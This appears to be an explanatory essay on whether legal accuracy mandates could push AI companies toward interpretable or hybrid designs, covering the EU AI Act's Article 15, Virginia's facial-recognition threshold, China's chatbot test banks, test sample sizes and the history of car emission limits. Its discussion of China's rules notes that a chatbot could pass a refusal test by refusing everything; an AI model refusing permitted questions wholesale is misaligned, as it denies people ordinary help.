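# Can accuracy rules for AI change which designs companies build?

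## What is an accuracy mandate, and how could it change a design?

An accuracy mandate is a legal limit on how often, or how badly, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be wrong. A legislature might require that software for reading chest X-rays miss no more than two tumours in a hundred, or that a chatbot for tax questions keep its rate of false answers below a fixed level. The company chooses how to meet the limit. It can train its present system for longer, add a program that checks the system's answers, or replace the system with a different kind. Most leading systems rest on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting up to billions of internal numbers, and people can seldom tell from those numbers why a system gave a particular answer. Some researchers think a mandate could push companies towards designs that people can inspect or check. Others expect companies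 to patch their existing designs, and expect small firms to face higher costs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, comes close to the first view. In *Not on the Best Path*, Hoffmann reports that Marcus complains that out of a huge number of possible AI models "we're stuck in one corner", and proposes joining neural networks to classical AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. Marcus also wants regulation. At a Seattle event that GeekWire covered, he called for outside audits, liability for major harm, and an approval process for risky new systems modeled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

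Marcus thinks policy can steer AI design, but in the statements below he doesn't claim that a required accuracy rate would do so. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Hendrix (2024) suggested to him that constraints such as privacy law, liability and independent oversight would also improve the science, and Marcus answered "That's right." But the most direct measure he then named was public funding for research into other forms of AI, followed by tax incentives. *Govern or Be Governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) summarises a 2025 talk by Marcus in which the pressure came from customers, who might refuse to use AI until companies deal with hallucination (false statements that a language model presents as fact). His slides for another talk sketch a good future in which regulation arrives in 2023 and new technology in 2025, but they don't explain how one would lead to the other.

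Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that developers should have to prove, before release, that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or defaming real people. He was calling for proof rather than an accuracy mandate, but he said an "important side-effect" would be more research on making AI predictable and controllable. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University would regulate design more directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposed that for some decisions the law forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate transparent one exists, and suggested that this could change how companies make money from machine learning.

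On the other side, Lyons (2025), in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*, argued that rules on model design raise the cost of entry, protect well-financed incumbents and make products alike. Lyons would have the law judge outputs instead, mostly under existing statutes. Critics writing in Fortune (2026) made a similar case by analogy, noting that societies punish crimes rather than imprison everyone who is capable of committing one. The two camps partly agree, since Gary Marcus, from the first camp, and his co-authors also warn that heavier regulation tends to entrench incumbents (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026, *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any*).

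### Black boxes, interpretable models and hybrids

A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin says this can be because the model is too complex or because it is secret. An ordinary chatbot is too complex to follow, even for engineers who can look at every number inside it. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could follow it well enough if the company published it.

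An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. A familiar example is a hospital risk score, where a doctor adds a point for age, another for a symptom, and reads the risk off a scale. Computers can also learn such models from data. Rudin describes one that predicts re-arrest using three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

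Hybrid systems, which many researchers call neurosymbolic, join a neural network to explicit rules, logic or search. A chatbot is a hybrid when it adds up someone's expenses by writing and running a short program. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is also a hybrid. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, describes it as a traditional search through a tree of possible moves, in which neural networks pick the branches to explore and evaluate the positions.

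The line between a hybrid and an add-on (a filter, search step or checker that a company places around an unchanged model) is blurry. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as neurosymbolic because its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line component made largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Yet those rules surround a language model that Anthropic also sells without them. If that is enough for a hybrid, then a mandate that only led companies to add checkers around the same networks would count as a success for hybrid design. It seems better to keep "redesign" for cases where the company changes the core of the system. The example is also evidence against the need for a mandate, since by Marcus's account Anthropic added the rules because it needed reliability, and he mentions no law that required them.

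### Rules about results and rules about means

An accuracy mandate, such as "no more than two errors in a hundred," is a performance standard, which Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues define in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* as a goal that companies must achieve, often with a threshold attached. A design standard, such as "no neural networks in sentencing," prescribes or forbids a particular technology. As the Mercatus Center puts it, the regulator then chooses the compliance technology for every business at once. Rudin's proposal falls between the two, since it forbids a kind of design only where an alternative performs equally well.

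A performance standard can also become a design standard without any change to its wording. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, the US Office of Management and Budget considers it misleading to call a rule a performance standard if it leaves only one feasible way to comply. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to steer AI design with an accuracy threshold, because the surest way to get hybrids would be to set a threshold that only hybrids can reach. Companies would then have no real choice of design.

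Russell said in 2023 that regulators could not simply prescribe the better design because nobody knew how to write such a requirement. Nuclear regulators can insist on a standard reactor design with known safety properties, but AI had no accepted template.

Critics are often targeting neither kind of rule. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, sorts rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they address one specific cause or the ultimate problem. An accuracy threshold requires a specific end, while general liability for harm, which Lyons and the *Fortune* critics prefer, requires a broad one. Colorado's 2024 AI law, Lyons's main example of a design mandate, required developers to document their efforts against bias, and users of the systems to adopt risk policies and carry out yearly assessments. Coglianese calls broad rules about means "management-based". That label fits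 the Colorado law better than "design standard" does, because a company could have done all of this without altering its model. Lyons's objection about compliance costs still applies, but the objection that such a law standardises products is much weaker.

A technology-forcing rule is one that companies cannot meet with the technology available when lawmakers adopt it. The classic American example is an air-pollution case, *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let states hold polluters to limits that no feasible commercial technology could yet meet (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1976), what makes such a standard technology-forcing is that it is set without a prior decision on whether it is economically and technically achievable. Whether an accuracy mandate is technology-forcing depends on how much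 accuracy it requires and by what date.

### A low error rate, an explanation and a proof

People who call for "reliable" or "accountable" AI may want a limit on errors, a duty to explain decisions, or a duty to prove that the software meets a specification. A system can satisfy one of these without the others. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. A limit on errors might allow four wrong decisions in every hundred, without requiring the bank to know which four were wrong or why. A duty to explain would require the bank to give each rejected applicant the reasons, but a clearly explained decision can still be wrong. A duty of proof would require formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the software meets a written specification. The specification might require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal.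 The proof would cover every possible applicant, but only for that property, so it would not show whether the bank lends to the right people.

Each requirement affects design differently. An error limit would not favour either COMPAS or the three-rule list, because their error rates are about the same. A duty to explain appears to favour the list, unless the law allows post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards for a model that stays opaque. Rudin points out that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Proof is the hardest of the three requirements for a large neural network to meet. Russell would still require providers to show that their systems meet the criteria, even if that proves impossible.

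### The cheapest design that passes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says its performance standards for toxic air pollution give every source the flexibility to find the most cost-effective way to comply. That flexibility is the usual argument for performance standards. It also suggests a simple model of how an AI company would respond to an accuracy mandate. The company would choose the cheapest design that reaches the required accuracy, or leave the market if even that design cost more than the market is worth.

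Let each available design *d* have an accuracy *a(d)* and an extra cost *c(d)*. Let *T* be the legal accuracy threshold and *V* the profit from staying in the market, before the cost of compliance. The company chooses the design with the lowest *c(d)* among those with *a(d)* ≥ *T*, if that cost is less than *V*.

Suppose a company sells a system that answers questions about insurance policies. The numbers here are invented. The current system answers 92% of questions correctly. An add-on that looks up each answer in the policy documents raises accuracy to 96% and costs $2 million. A new architecture would reach 99% and cost $50 million. The product is worth $80 million in profit, and customers would pay nothing extra for better accuracy.

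| Threshold (invented) | Cheapest design that passes | Extra cost (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Present system | None | No change |
| 95% | Present system with add-on | $2 million | Add-on |
| 98% | New architecture | $50 million | Redesign |
| 99.5% | None | – | Withdrawal or delay |

Only one of the four thresholds changes the architecture. With these figures, the company redesigns its product if the threshold is above 96% and no higher than 99%. If the threshold is higher than that, the company delays the product or takes it off the market. Between 92% and 96% it patches the existing design, and at 92% or below it changes nothing. A stricter rule therefore doesn't always give the company a stronger push to redesign. At 99.5% the rule is technology-forcing, and its supporters would hope for research into an even better design. The company will pay for that research if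 it expects the result to cost less than $80 million and to arrive before the deadline. Otherwise it will lobby for a later deadline or stop selling.

The assumption about customers also matters. If customers would pay $60 million more for 99% accuracy, the company would build the new architecture even without a law.

### When a threshold steers design

The mandate will move the company to a new architecture only if cheap fixes can't meet it. *Radical Technology-Forcing* reports that American firms met nearly all of the first round of water-pollution standards, and most of the second, by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. Discharges fell enormously, but the firms' policies did not change much. Add-ons also improve while legislators deliberate. If a better document search raised the insurance system's accuracy to 98.2% for $10 million, the company would meet the table's 98%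 threshold with another patch rather than a new architecture.

A better design must also be feasible and cost less than the market is worth. Rudin concedes that the technology for interpretable models has to exist before people can use it, and in many of the fields she studies it does. But she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on well-organised data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Both kinds would then pass the same threshold. Rudin adds that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that a company may lose its licence fees once anyone can copy the rules. For the company, the black box is therefore often still the cheapest design that passes. An accuracy mandate can steer companies towards interpretable models only where those models are more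 accurate or cheaper, and the law would need something like Rudin's ban where they only match black boxes.

The test also affects the design, because the company designs for the accuracy the regulator measures, which may differ from the accuracy users get. Rudin cites a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's illness. A network like that can do well on images from familiar machines but badly after a hospital buys new ones. In the invented example, the official questions might happen to be easy for the document search, so that the add-on scores 98.5% on the test but 96% in use. The company would then meet the 98% requirement for $2 million and keep its architecture.

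Finally, the company has to believe that it would lose more by breaking the rule than by redesigning. Fortune (2023) reported that Russell proposed removing offending systems from the market and fining the developer 10% of annual revenue, which he called a "huge incentive" to design systems differently. In the example, if the company's revenue is $400 million, the fine is $40 million. If the company redesigns, it keeps $30 million of its $80 million profit. If it ignores the 98% rule, it keeps all $80 million unless the regulator catches it, in which case it loses the $80 million and pays the fine. With a probability *p* of getting caught, ignoring the rule is worth 80 − 120*p* million dollars on average, so redesign is the better choice only when *p* is above about 42%. If the penalty were instead a single $10 million fine with no removal, ignoring the rule would be more profitable than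 redesigning even if detection were certain.

Whether a company expects the rule to last matters as much as whether it expects to be inspected. Colorado's legislature has since replaced the audit requirements of its 2024 law with narrower transparency duties. Sonnenfeld and colleagues recount that a federal court stayed the original act in April 2026, and that the attorney general then put off enforcing the replacement until the state had written the detailed rules. A company that had spent $50 million on a new architecture to satisfy the 2024 law would have done worse than a rival that waited.

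## How does a law turn "accurate" into a test?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently for as long as they are in use. It doesn't set a number for accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because they do a job listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or helping the police. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that must already be checked by an outside examiner under EU law before sale, such as MRI scanners. The Act creates no direct duty for other AI to be accurate, so Article 15 doesn't cover a chatbot that invents court cases unless its maker sells it for one of the listed uses.

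In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked what a developer would have to do to comply with Article 15. They explain that the article uses "accuracy" more loosely than machine learning does, where it means the share of answers that are right. When the European Commission ordered technical standards for the Act, it defined accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The looseness is deliberate, because EU product laws state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards, so that the law doesn't go out of date. Article 15 is therefore a performance standard, but the legislators didn't specify its target.

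The company is the first to decide what counts as accurate. It chooses the measures of accuracy, justifies them in a technical file, and records the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people. In most cases it also decides for itself whether the system complies. National authorities can check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. Under Article 15 the company proposes the threshold *T*, which the law fixed in the invented insurance example. The company will probably propose a threshold that its present system already meets.

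Recital 74 in the Act's preamble could work against that, because it ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the general state of the art. If a rival's hybrid made half as many errors at a similar price, an authority might argue that the older network's accuracy was no longer appropriate. Nobody can test that argument until the requirement applies, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### The choices behind a score

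To judge whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate", somebody has to pick a metric, decide how to weigh it against others, choose the test data, and set a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate these four choices with software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, starting with an app that claimed 99.8% accuracy.

Suppose 100,000 people use an app that checks photographs for melanoma, and 200 of them have it. (These numbers, and the detectors below, are invented.) A program that always answers "no melanoma", without examining the photograph, is right about 99,800 people. Its accuracy is 99.8%, but it misses all 200 cancers. Davenport, in *Symbolic Computation, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, gives the similar example of a cancer that 1% of people have, where a test that always comes back negative is 99% accurate.

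The table compares that program with two that do examine the photograph. Recall is the share of melanomas that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick people it classifies correctly and the share of healthy people it classifies correctly.

| Detector (invented) | Melanomas found, of 200 | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
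|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | – | 50% |
| Moderate | 180 | 4,990 | 95.0% | 90% | 3.5% | 92.5% |
| Cautious | 196 | 14,970 | 85.0% | 98% | 1.3% | 91.5% |

Of these detectors, the useless one scores highest on accuracy, the moderate one on balanced accuracy and the cautious one on recall. Davenport quotes Article 13 of the Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy "including its metrics", so a hospital would at least learn which measure the company had chosen.

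Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A developer can correct for this by counting each missed melanoma as *U* errors. The always-"no" program then has 200*U* errors and the moderate detector has 20*U* + 4,990, so the moderate detector is better once *U* is above about 28. The cautious detector is better than the moderate one only when *U* is above about 624. A patients' group and a health insurer could easily disagree about whether *U* should be 100 or 1,000, and no experiment would settle it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that people can dispute whether such a factor exists at all, since it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

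Companies often merge several metrics into one score, which hides how much weight each metric gets. The common F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), where a higher β gives more weight to recall. The moderate detector scores higher than the cautious one until β reaches about 23, even though a developer who thinks recall is ten times as important as precision might set β at 10 and expect the cautious one to win. An auditor who saw only the final score would have little chance of working out how the company had weighed precision against recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting each metric separately, though somebody then has to set a threshold for each.

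The test data can change the result just as much. The moderate detector's precision is only 3.5% because healthy people vastly outnumber the sick. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 95% on a test set that was half melanomas and half harmless moles. Both figures would be correct, but a clinic could use only the lower one to estimate how many of its referrals would be needless.

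An average can also hide the system's failure on a particular group. The moderate detector misses 20 of the 200 melanomas. If ten of the 200 were on dark skin, it could miss all ten and still have 90% recall. The duty to record accuracy for particular groups should reveal this, provided the test set includes enough people from each. Developers usually try to match the test set to the population on several properties, such as sex, ethnicity and age, but with limited data they often match each property separately. A set with the right share of women and the right share of black patients may still include hardly any black women. Small samples also make the scores uncertain. With 200 melanomas, a measured recall of 90% is compatible with a true recall between roughly 85% and 94%.

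The obvious way to set the threshold is to compare the software with people, but the company must still choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the threshold should depend on the software's job. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, but software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer could do worse and still be useful. If the software does something nobody did before, the company has nothing to compare it with, so it must decide for itself how much harm is acceptable.

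They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. This is convincing if it means one number for both hiring software and MRI scanners, but less so for a single task. Once a regulator has fixed the task, the patients and the metric, "find at least 95 melanomas in every 100" is a usable rule, even though people will disagree about whether 95 is the right number.

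### A later deadline and a missing standard

When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply that August. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A melanoma detector would normally count as a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply.

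The treatment of older products may affect the design of AI systems more than the delay does. Under the amended Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that replaced an old opaque model with a new architecture would have to meet Article 15's accuracy requirement, while a small patch might not count as a significant change. The requirement therefore gives the company a reason to leave the old model alone, even though the requirement's supporters might hope for a redesign.

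The regulation narrows the scope of Article 15. The article no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, which machinery law covers instead. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the accuracy requirement where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

Missing standards were one reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is a technical document that Europe's standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company follows a standard the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that its system complies, and the authorities have to prove otherwise. This is much safer for the company than defending its own idea of "appropriate".

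The standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one of the harmonised standards. It covers quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes in terms of governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and a company can do all of these well and still sell an inaccurate system.

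The accuracy standard is much further behind. In April, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to be Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework", numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) and also covering robustness. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy has become Part 4, or prEN 18229-4, and robustness Part 5. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on Part 4 and lists no draft.

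The renumbering has led to errors in official sources. DIN's summary of Part 2 describes transparency but still carries the old title, "Accuracy and robustness". An interim guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy.

When a draft of Part 4 appears, it probably won't set a minimum level of accuracy as a number. StandICT.eu lists its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector, and a document that broad can hardly set how many melanomas a detector may miss. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly criticizes the planned standards on robustness for addressing all uses at once and not yet giving the detail that particular uses need. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to specify how companies should select, measure and document their metrics, but to let them decide what level is acceptable.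 Narrower documents are also being developed, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that a draft on computer vision had been through public consultation. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific documents will specify which risks are acceptable.

Whoever writes these documents will have a large say in what "accurate" means in practice, and outsiders have limited influence on the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track that the standards bodies adopted to save time. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the bodies can skip the formal vote, and they then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*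 (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in late November 2026 to make the process more open.

### Rules that name a number

Virginia's law sets a metric and a threshold, and relies on tests run by someone other than the vendor. Since July 2022, the state has allowed local police to use facial recognition only if the algorithm has scored "at least 98 percent true positives" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The algorithm must also perform about equally well across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

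A true positive is a correct match for a person who is in the database. The statute sets no limit on false matches, even though they can get an innocent person arrested. The algorithm also needs to reach 98% on only one relevant dataset, regardless of how it does on the others.

The best vendors could also meet the threshold easily, without changing their designs. In a 2018 report for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that, with good portrait photographs, the most accurate algorithms had error rates below 0.2% when searching for a person in a database of 12 million. Four years later, Virginia's law allowed ten times as many misses. There seems to be no public evidence that any vendor changed its design because of the law.

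The NIST report does describe a change of architecture. Between 2013 and 2018, developers supplemented or replaced their older methods with deep neural networks, and errors fell dramatically. Virginia had no minimum score at the time, but vendors were competing for customers and NIST was publishing their results. The change should worry supporters of interpretable models, because the neural networks were, if anything, more opaque than the older methods.

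China sets more numerical thresholds than Virginia, but most of them don't measure whether answers are true. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which providers use in the security assessment for public chatbots. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a separate bank that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those drawn from a bank that it ought to answer. Without that last limit, a chatbot could do well on the refusal test by refusing everything, just as the melanoma program scores 99.8% by always answering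 "no".

The main question bank covers 31 risks. Seventeen of them concern forbidden political and social content or discrimination, and each of these risks needs at least 50 questions. Seriously inaccurate content is listed as a risk for sensitive services such as medical information and needs only 20 questions, so a chatbot could get many facts wrong and still pass.

The Chinese document also steers providers towards add-ons by calling for a list of about 10,000 keywords, and for classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to filter training data and assess what the chatbot writes. As in Virginia, there seems to be no public evidence that a developer changed architecture to reach the required rates.

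New York's legislators chose to require a warning rather than limit errors. Under Assembly Bill A3411B, operators of generative AI would have to display a clear notice that its outputs may be inaccurate, or face a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported in March 2026 that the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting delivery to Governor Kathy Hochul for signature. Even if signed, the bill would give companies no reason to change a design, because the cheapest way to comply is to add a line of text to the screen, and a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers would carry the same notice as one that is wrong half the time.

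### How many test cases a limit needs

Suppose a legislature has settled the metric, the data and the threshold, and the threshold is an error rate of *p*. Testers give the system *n* cases, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it makes no mistakes. They still can't conclude that it never errs, because it may have been lucky. If its true error rate were exactly *p*, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the testers need that chance to be 5% or less:

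(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works for small *p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

Testers need about 300 cases to check a limit of 1 error in 100, and about 3 million to check a limit of 1 in 1,000,000. If an expert takes five minutes to check each answer, the smaller test takes 25 hours and the larger one 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

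These minimums assume the system makes no mistakes during the test. If the testers plan to allow one mistake, they need about 4.7/*p* cases, or roughly 470 for the 1-in-100 limit. Good systems will often need that allowance. A system that errs once in 200 cases, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. For a 90% chance, its true error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,850. A company that is unsure of passing could improve its system that much, but a longer test that allows a few errors would often be cheaper.

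Rare conditions make testing even harder. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 melanoma in 100, the testers need 300 melanomas, and at 200 per 100,000 people they would have to screen about 150,000 people at random. They could collect known cases from hospitals instead, but those might be more advanced and easier to spot than the ones the app will be used on. The company may also update its model every month, and an error-free test of the old version proves nothing about the new one unless the testers have some reason to think the change was harmless.

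Testing can therefore enforce an error limit of 1 in 100 in most fields. Whether it can enforce 1 in 1,000,000 depends largely on who marks the answers. If a computer can mark them, as when a program's result has a known correct value, testing 3 million cases may be affordable. If doctors or lawyers have to mark them, it is not, and a regulator who wanted such a low error rate would need evidence about how the system works as well as a count of its mistakes. That would give companies a reason to build systems that people can inspect or check, even if an opaque system made just as few errors.

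## How did emission limits change the car engine?

Nobody has documented a numerical limit changing the architecture of an AI system, so people who expect an accuracy mandate to do this have to argue from other industries. Their best example is the American car. In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Per mile driven, that meant at most 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide, 0.41 of hydrocarbons and 0.4 of nitrogen oxides. No technology on the market could meet these limits. The historian Johnson (2016) points out in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that the Act let companies choose how to meet them, so it was a performance standard as well as a technology-forcing rule.

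Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president at Ford, warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Thirty years later, every new car had equipment that could cut all three pollutants by more than 95%, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). The Act eventually worked, but the limits took effect years late, most companies first responded with an add-on, and the most original new engine never spread beyond the company that developed it.

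### Converters before 1970

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system where a catalyst (a metal that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up) helps turn harmful gases into harmless ones. Carmakers knew about converters long before the Act. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, recounts that in 1957 an industry research group judged them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. The group also warned readers not to expect them on cars soon. The converters were noisy, hot, bulky and slow to warm up, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

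California tried to speed up the adoption of exhaust controls with a 1963 law that would make them compulsory within a year once the state had certified that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit devices of their own for the 1966 model year. They adjusted the carburettor, which mixes fuel with air, and the timing of the spark, and all but Chrysler added an air pump. Chrysler's version cost less than the outside firms' devices, and the other carmakers' versions cost about the same. Because the carmakers could meet California's limit by modifying their existing engines, they did not buy the converters.

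The first federal limits, for 1968 cars, led carmakers to do more tuning of the same kind. The 1970 Act set much stricter limits, as the table shows.

| Limit or test result (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
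| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1977 law, for 1980 and 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Volvo with three-way converter, tested 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

### The hearings and the delays

The Act allowed the EPA's administrator to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. Companies had to show that they had tried in good faith and that effective technology was still unavailable, and the suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Volvo applied first, in March 1972, followed by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, held three weeks of hearings and refused all five requests.

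Nobody knew how far emissions technology had come, because since 1969 a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) had forbidden carmakers to share their research on it, Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. The EPA's hearings brought out some of this information, partly because suppliers contradicted the carmakers who were their customers. Engelhard, a precious-metals company that made catalysts, announced in 1972 that a converter had met the 1975 limits for the required 50,000 miles. Ford, which had ordered converters from Engelhard, replied that the test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle and had used lead-free fuel and special oil that drivers would not be able to buy. Engelhard's officials later said Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, which Chrysler denied.

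In February 1973 a federal appeals court ordered Ruckelshaus to reconsider. It held that wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one. He granted the delay on 11 April. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) gives his reasons. By then the technology almost worked. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had finished 50,000 miles, three met the 1975 limits and two came close. Ruckelshaus thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried mainly about mass production. The industry would have to make about ten million converters in the first year with no experience of making them, and a fault could halt assembly lines across the country. Two makers of converter parts shared this worry, and Ruckelshaus gave their testimony weight because a delay would cost them money.

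Ruckelshaus then set interim limits that would bring in the converter gradually. In most of the country, most models could meet the limits without one. In California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, he set limits strict enough that he expected every passenger car to need a converter. He rejected California's own, looser limit on carbon monoxide "to insure that catalysts are used in California". The California rule was still written in grams per mile, but it was close to a design standard because Ruckelshaus had chosen the number to get a particular device.

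More delays followed. The EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year in July 1973, and Congress put off the original limits again in 1974. In 1975 Russell Train, then head of the EPA, allowed another year because converters might emit dangerous sulphates, though they turned out not to. In August 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. According to Resources, the law kept the original 0.4 only as a research objective and let the EPA waive the stricter carbon monoxide limit or give small manufacturers more time on nitrogen oxides. A limit of 0.4 took effect for new cars in 1994, 18 years after the date in the original Act.

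Colorado's retreat on AI rewarded the companies that waited. The delays to the emission limits did so less than one might expect, because GM had already spent heavily on converters, by one estimate $215 million. Once a large company has paid to comply, it has a reason to defend the rule against its rivals. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the limits for several years, GM testified that converters were ready for 1975 cars.

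### From an add-on to electronic control

Petrol turns into carbon dioxide and water when it burns completely, but leaves hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide when it doesn't. Very hot combustion also produces nitrogen oxides, by making nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. All three pollutants are difficult to clean up inside the engine because the hot, thorough burning that removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide tends to produce more nitrogen oxides.

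Most companies fitted their 1975 cars with oxidation converters, which dealt only with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. These gases reacted with oxygen as they passed over platinum, or platinum and palladium. The converter was an add-on that treated the exhaust after it left the engine. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 1975 car's emission controls would cost about $160 more than a 1973 car's, including $57 for the catalyst.

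Cars with catalytic converters had to run on unleaded fuel, so even this add-on required oil companies to supply it. The 1957 researchers had hoped for a catalyst that could tolerate lead.

The converter also let engineers retune the engine to burn fuel more efficiently, because the exhaust system now removed much of the pollution. GM told Congress that the savings on fuel would cover the device's $150 price. It put converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the limits without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third.

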